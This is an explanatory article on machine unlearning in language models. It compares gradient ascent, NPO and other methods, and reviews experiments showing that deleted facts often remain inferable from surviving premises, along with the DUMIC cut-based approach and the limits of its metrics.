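An operator who can't predict what a model will lose along with t can still unlearn t and measure the losses afterwards. Most methods build on gradient ascent, which is training in reverse, or on negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the same steps as gradient ascent but multiplies each one by a factor that shrinks as the target sentence becomes improbable:

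W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the sentence's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a setting the operator chooses. W starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the sentence becomes less probable. With β at 0.1, a common choice, W is still two thirds when the sentence has become a thousand times less probable, so NPO at this setting behaves much like gradient ascent.

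Neither method uses rules or premises. The operator supplies a text to forget, and anything else the model loses is a side effect. An operator who also wants to remove the premises can hope the model loses them as a side effect, or can find them first and add them to the text.

### One invented fact at a time

Wu and colleagues tested the hopeful approach in 2024 on their invented family network of 700 facts. They trained GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on it. They chose five facts for each of 11 family relations, such as child, aunt and nephew, and unlearned each of the 55 facts separately, increasing the strength of the method in steps. At each step they recorded recall (the share of a minimal deletion set that the model had lost) and accuracy (the share of the other facts that it had kept).

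Besides gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, they tried a method called Who's Harry Potter, which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich developed in 2023 to remove the novels from a model. The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8:

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
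| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, but the model still lost about 160 of its 700 facts in order to forget one. When Wu and colleagues instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, the best recall on the two Llama models was 0.75.

A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient goal, because any recall below 1 leaves the target derivable. Every deletion set contains a minimal one, so an operator must remove at least one minimal set in full to block every support. In Camila's family, removing t, m, f and s gives a recall of 0.8 and an accuracy of 1, which would be a success on both measures. But the model still holds g (Ivo's paternal grandmother is Camila) and i (Ivo's father is Wyatt), and R5 derives t from them.

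Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss of accuracy, so the larger loss came from removing the premises. It did weaken the premises more than most other facts, since recall was higher than the quarter or so expected from a model that had lost a random quarter of its knowledge. That doesn't necessarily mean that forgetting followed the rules. The test questions give both names and ask for the relation, as in "Who is Wyatt to Camila?", and the answer is one of 11 words. Training against the answer "Child" could weaken the model's answers to many similar questions about the same people, whether or not those answers imply t. Chen and colleagues' finding that forgetting follows similar gradients is consistent with this explanation. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent left more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts in place but only about 60 per cent of the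 family relationships.

Who's Harry Potter failed for a reason that a stronger setting can't fix. The method overtrains a copy of the model on the target text, then lowers the probability of any word that the copy gives a higher probability than the original model does. A copy overtrained on "Camila's child is Wyatt" may not give a higher probability to h (Camila's husband is Xavier), and in that case the method leaves h alone. Wu and colleagues raised the strength setting to 100 million, and recall still plateaued at a low level.

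The other three methods did better on the larger models, by about 0.1 in many of the comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, which helps the forgetting spread to the right facts. This is only a guess, because the comparison covers just two small models and two larger ones, which also differ in their training data.

### Facts that models learned from ordinary text

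Wei and colleagues tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training, giving up the control that invented facts allow. For each of two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they took 200 target facts from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million triples built mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

The researchers trained the models to forget only the targets, then searched for remaining facts that supported each one. Starting from the subject of the target, they collected the people, places and things within three links of it in YAGO3-10 and asked the model whether each candidate fact was true. They kept the facts that the model confidently accepted and repeated the search from there, building chains of up to three facts. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how surely the target followed from these facts alone. The forgetting score is the average relative fall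 in this rating after unlearning. A score of 1 means that o4-mini could no longer infer any target, and a negative score means that the targets had become easier to infer on average.

One fact targeted for unlearning was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Wei and colleagues measured the model's doubt by its entropy, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it splits it evenly between two. They counted a fact as held if the model answered "yes" with an entropy of at most 1. Unlearning raised the target's entropy from 0.252 to 1.127, so it counted as forgotten. But the model still held that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441), and the judge inferred the target from those two facts.

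That inference is a reasonable guess, not a deduction, since architects can be known for their work for a client without having designed all its buildings. The result also depends on the entropy limit. A limit of 0.5 would have excluded the first of the two supporting facts and so removed this route from the test, even though an entropy of 0.512 means that the model still answered "yes" with a probability of at least 88 per cent. Wei and colleagues also found that, overall, unlearning methods appear to work better when the limit is stricter.

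They tested five methods, each in a version that changed all the weights and a version, called LoRA, that trained only a small set of added weights. Two of the methods also train on facts to keep. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on other facts, and SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the facts to keep and disagree on the targets. The operator wrote the targets either as sentences or as questions with the answer "yes". These are five of the 40 combinations:

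| Model, method and form of the targets | Score, target alone | Score, with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama, NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama, NegGrad+, questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, SCRUB, questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

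The last column covers facts that are within three links of a target but weren't among its supporting facts. It gives the share of these facts for which the model's answer was the same before and after unlearning.

The score nearly always falls once the judge can use the supporting facts, and in more than half of the combinations it falls by over 30 per cent. Some of these percentages exaggerate the problem. A drop from 0.181 to 0.010, for example, is 94 per cent, but the method had done little to remove the target even before inference was considered. The trade-off between forgetting and preserving nearby answers is the stronger result. Only two of the 40 combinations (the second and fourth rows of the table) cut the judge's ratings by more than half on average while leaving at least 80 per cent of nearby answers unchanged.

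The highest scores came mostly from questions, where the training directly makes the model less likely to answer "yes". This training can make a model reject true statements in general, and NegGrad+ changed Llama's answers on more than four fifths of the nearby facts. Llama's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 0.633 to 0.627, so an operator who checked just a general benchmark would have missed the damage.

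These results all depend on the judge. Wei and colleagues compared its ratings on 50 targets with those of three doctoral students and found a strong correlation. When the judge and the students disagreed, usually either the students had overlooked a way to infer the target from a group of 50 to 100 facts, or the judge had missed an inference with several steps. The ratings therefore probably understate what a patient person with a good judge could infer.

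### Finding the supports before deleting

DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts) instead adds premises to the forget set. Wang and colleagues published this three-stage method in September 2026.

1. **Search.** The operator asks the model for facts about the subject of the target and collects the people and things it mentions. A tool called the Jacobian lens adds names that the model's intermediate layers represent but that don't appear in the answer. For each name, the operator asks the model whether it has a relation to the current person and, if so, which. The search continues from each new name until it reaches the object of the target or a maximum length. At the last step, the operator only asks whether there is a link to the object, which keeps the number of questions down.
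2. **Select.** A chain from subject to object need not imply anything, so a language model judges whether the facts in each chain together support the target. The operator then checks, with multiple-choice questions, which of these facts the model confidently holds.
3. **Sever.** The operator merges the remaining chains into one network and finds the cut with the lowest total confidence. The facts in the cut go into the forget set with the target.

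When asked about Camila, the model might mention Xavier and Nora but not her grandson. If "Ivo" shows up in its intermediate layers, the operator can ask how Camila and Ivo are related, get g, and then find i by asking how Ivo and Wyatt are related. The operator also has to set a minimum chain length. If the minimum is two facts, the search will miss m (Wyatt's mother is Camila), which implies t on its own.

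Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in h, 0.8 in f, 0.9 in n, 0.6 in s, 0.5 in g and 0.9 in i. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.9, removes f, s and g. Together with t and m, these are the five facts that the operator removed at the beginning. Logic alone doesn't settle whether to remove h or f, so DUMIC uses the model's confidence to choose. This keeps the facts the model is most confident in, on the assumption that they are also the most useful. But models are usually more confident in facts about famous people, so DUMIC will tend to remove facts about their obscure relatives.

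Wang and colleagues tested the method on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, with facts from the seven Harry Potter novels. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a reference graph of 1,862 characters, places and other things and 4,122 facts from the text. From this graph they chose, for each model, the 100 facts it knew that had the most supporting chains. The search did not use the graph, which allowed them to check what the search had found:

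| | Gemma4-31B-Base | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Chains kept, using answers only | 828 | 2,218 |
| Chains kept, with the Jacobian lens | 1,376 | 2,618 |
| Chains kept when searching the reference graph | 2,794 | 3,197 |
| Targets with at least one chain, answers only | 76% | 91% |
| Targets with at least one chain, with the lens | 93% | 96% |

The lens helps, especially on Gemma. But 93 per cent coverage means that the search found at least one chain for 93 of the 100 targets, and an operator needs every chain. On Gemma, the search found about half as many chains as the reference graph contained. Some of those may not be in the graph, so the search may have missed more than half of the graph's chains.

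The search took 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, which is practical. For a private request like Camila's, the operator could run the search but could not measure its coverage, because no novel contains a complete account of her family. Wang and colleagues also used Gemini in the search, and an operator who did the same would send the fact Camila wants forgotten to another company's model.

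### Target only, every support, or a cut

Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets. One has only the 100 targets. Another adds every supporting fact that the search found, and DUMIC adds only the facts in the cut. They ran each set with five unlearning methods, and the table gives the results for NPO with a retain term, meaning that the model also trains on an equal number of facts to keep:

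| Model | Forget set | Facts in the set | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.814 |
| Gemma | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Gemma | All supporting facts | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Gemma | Cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen | None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Qwen | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
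| Qwen | All supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| Qwen | Cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

On Gemma, deleting every support works almost perfectly, but it changes the model's answers to four fifths of the nearby questions. The cut preserves most of the nearby knowledge but leaves much of the supporting structure intact. On Qwen, the cut achieves most of the benefit of deleting every support with little loss of nearby knowledge. Of these experiments, this result came closest to removing facts together with their premises.

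Gemma did worse still with methods that had no retain term. Applying gradient ascent or NPO to all the supporting facts gave a perfect forgetting score of 1.000, but the model kept none of its answers to nearby questions and scored zero on the reasoning test. It still scored about 0.73 on the general knowledge test, down from 0.76. That test compares the probabilities the model assigns to several given answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

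The comparison is unstable across the other methods. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model as a reference. Using it to delete every support on Gemma gave a forgetting score of 0.809 and left 79 per cent of nearby answers unchanged, a respectable result for a setting that did severe damage elsewhere. With gradient ascent and a retain term, deleting the cut on Gemma scored 0.491, while deleting the much larger set of all supports scored only 0.208.

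### What the forgetting score counts

Wang and colleagues' forgetting score has the same name as Wei's but is a different measure, and it uses no judge. For each supporting chain in the reference graph, the tester asks the unlearned model about every fact in the chain. If the model gets any fact wrong or answers "unknown", the chain scores 1. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in confidence in the weakest fact. For example, if confidence in h stays at 0.9 and confidence in f drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the chain scores 0.5. The tester averages these scores over the chains for each target and then over the targets.

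Averaging over chains overstates how well the methods work. A target with nine broken chains and one intact chain scores 0.9, but a user needs only the intact one to infer the target. Wang and colleagues' own definition of deep unlearning requires confidence in every listed chain to fall to the threshold or below. A score of 0.883 on Qwen could therefore still leave many targets that a user can infer. Wei's judge is given all the supporting facts at once, so a single good route can keep its rating high.

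A model that has stopped working also gets a perfect score, since it answers every question wrongly. Peleg and colleagues warned that a careless benchmark can't distinguish forgetting from damage. Here the operator can tell them apart only by also checking the measure of nearby knowledge. That measure excludes every fact in the target's supporting chains, so a method gets no direct credit for sparing one. A cut is meant to delete f and keep h, but neither measure changes if the model loses h too. The cut does better on nearby knowledge mainly because it trains against fewer facts. Wu and colleagues' accuracy is stricter about h, because it counts the loss of h as damage if the deletion set needed only f.

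The score also omits chains outside the reference graph. If Gemma learned from a film or an interview that two characters are related, and the books don't mention it, the tester won't ask about it. A low score is therefore good evidence that supporting facts remain in the model, but a high score shows only that the model has lost the chains that two other models found in the novels.

Training on more examples also raises the score, whether or not they are premises. To check this, Wang and colleagues enlarged the target-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the size of the set with the cut. These are the results for two of the methods:

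| Method | Targets only, 100 examples | Targets only, 236 examples | Targets and cut, 236 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, forgetting score | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| NPO, nearby answers unchanged | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.777 |
| NPO with retain term, forgetting score | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 |
| NPO with retain term, nearby answers unchanged | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.891 |

For plain NPO, three quarters of the improvement came from the extra training, and the premises raised the score by only 0.033 while reducing nearby knowledge by 0.093. For NPO with a retain term, about half of the improvement came from the choice of premises. With all five methods, the cut scored between 0.033 and 0.167 higher than the enlarged target-only set but did more damage to nearby knowledge. Choosing premises therefore helps, but much less than it appears to in the comparison with 100 targets.

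More passes over the data didn't help much either. On Qwen, the forgetting score rose mainly in the first two or three passes and then levelled off, but the model generally kept losing nearby knowledge. With gradient ascent, the share of nearby answers that stayed unchanged fell from about 0.92 to 0.74 over five passes.

### Where the results disagree

The three groups give different answers to whether the premises survive when an operator targets only the fact. Wei and colleagues found that they usually do. Wang and colleagues trained on the target facts alone, and four of their five methods scored about 0.8 on Qwen, which suggests that most of the chains broke anyway. This may be because they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. Those facts probably concern the same central characters, so a fact about one Weasley is likely to be both a target and a premise for another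 target. When they used LoRA on the same model, target-only training scored between −0.643 and 0.109, and a negative score means that the model had on balance become more confident of the premises.

The cut fell well short of solving the problem in that setting. With LoRA, it raised gradient ascent's score from 0.109 to 0.789, but only 0.730 of nearby answers were unchanged and the reasoning score had fallen from 0.900 to 0.622. NPO with a retain term did almost no damage but removed almost nothing, with a score of −0.051.

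The number of targets also matters, but its effects differed between the two studies. In Wei's experiments, larger forget sets did more damage to nearby facts and to the supporting facts, which narrowed the gap between forgetting the target and preventing its inference. In Wang's, the average score with the cut fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. For SimNPO it fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search covers the additional targets less well. They also added targets in order from most supporting chains to fewest, so the later ones are less connected and probably gain less from the deletion of their neighbours. A company with thousands of requests can't assume that results for 50 facts will hold.

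The newer results also don't support the idea that larger models make deep unlearning easier. Gemma is slightly larger than Qwen, but the cut scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on Gemma and between 0.88 and 0.94 on Qwen. The ranking of methods also differed. With the cut, gradient ascent with a retain term was the best of the five methods on Qwen and the worst on Gemma.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the models learned the facts. Wu and colleagues taught their invented family to each model shortly before unlearning it, while Wei and Wang used facts from the models' ordinary training, often seen in many wordings. Varied wordings may fix a fact more firmly, which would make it harder to remove, or they may lead the model to store it in a more orderly form, which would help when the forget request is worded differently from the original text. Training order matters too. Yu and colleagues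 found that forgetting was nearly always slowest for whatever the model had learned last, and every fact in Wu's network was learned last. Invented facts may therefore make removal look harder than it would be for facts that a model learned early. To find out, researchers would have to teach the same family to one model at the start of its training and to another at the end, then delete the same premises from both.
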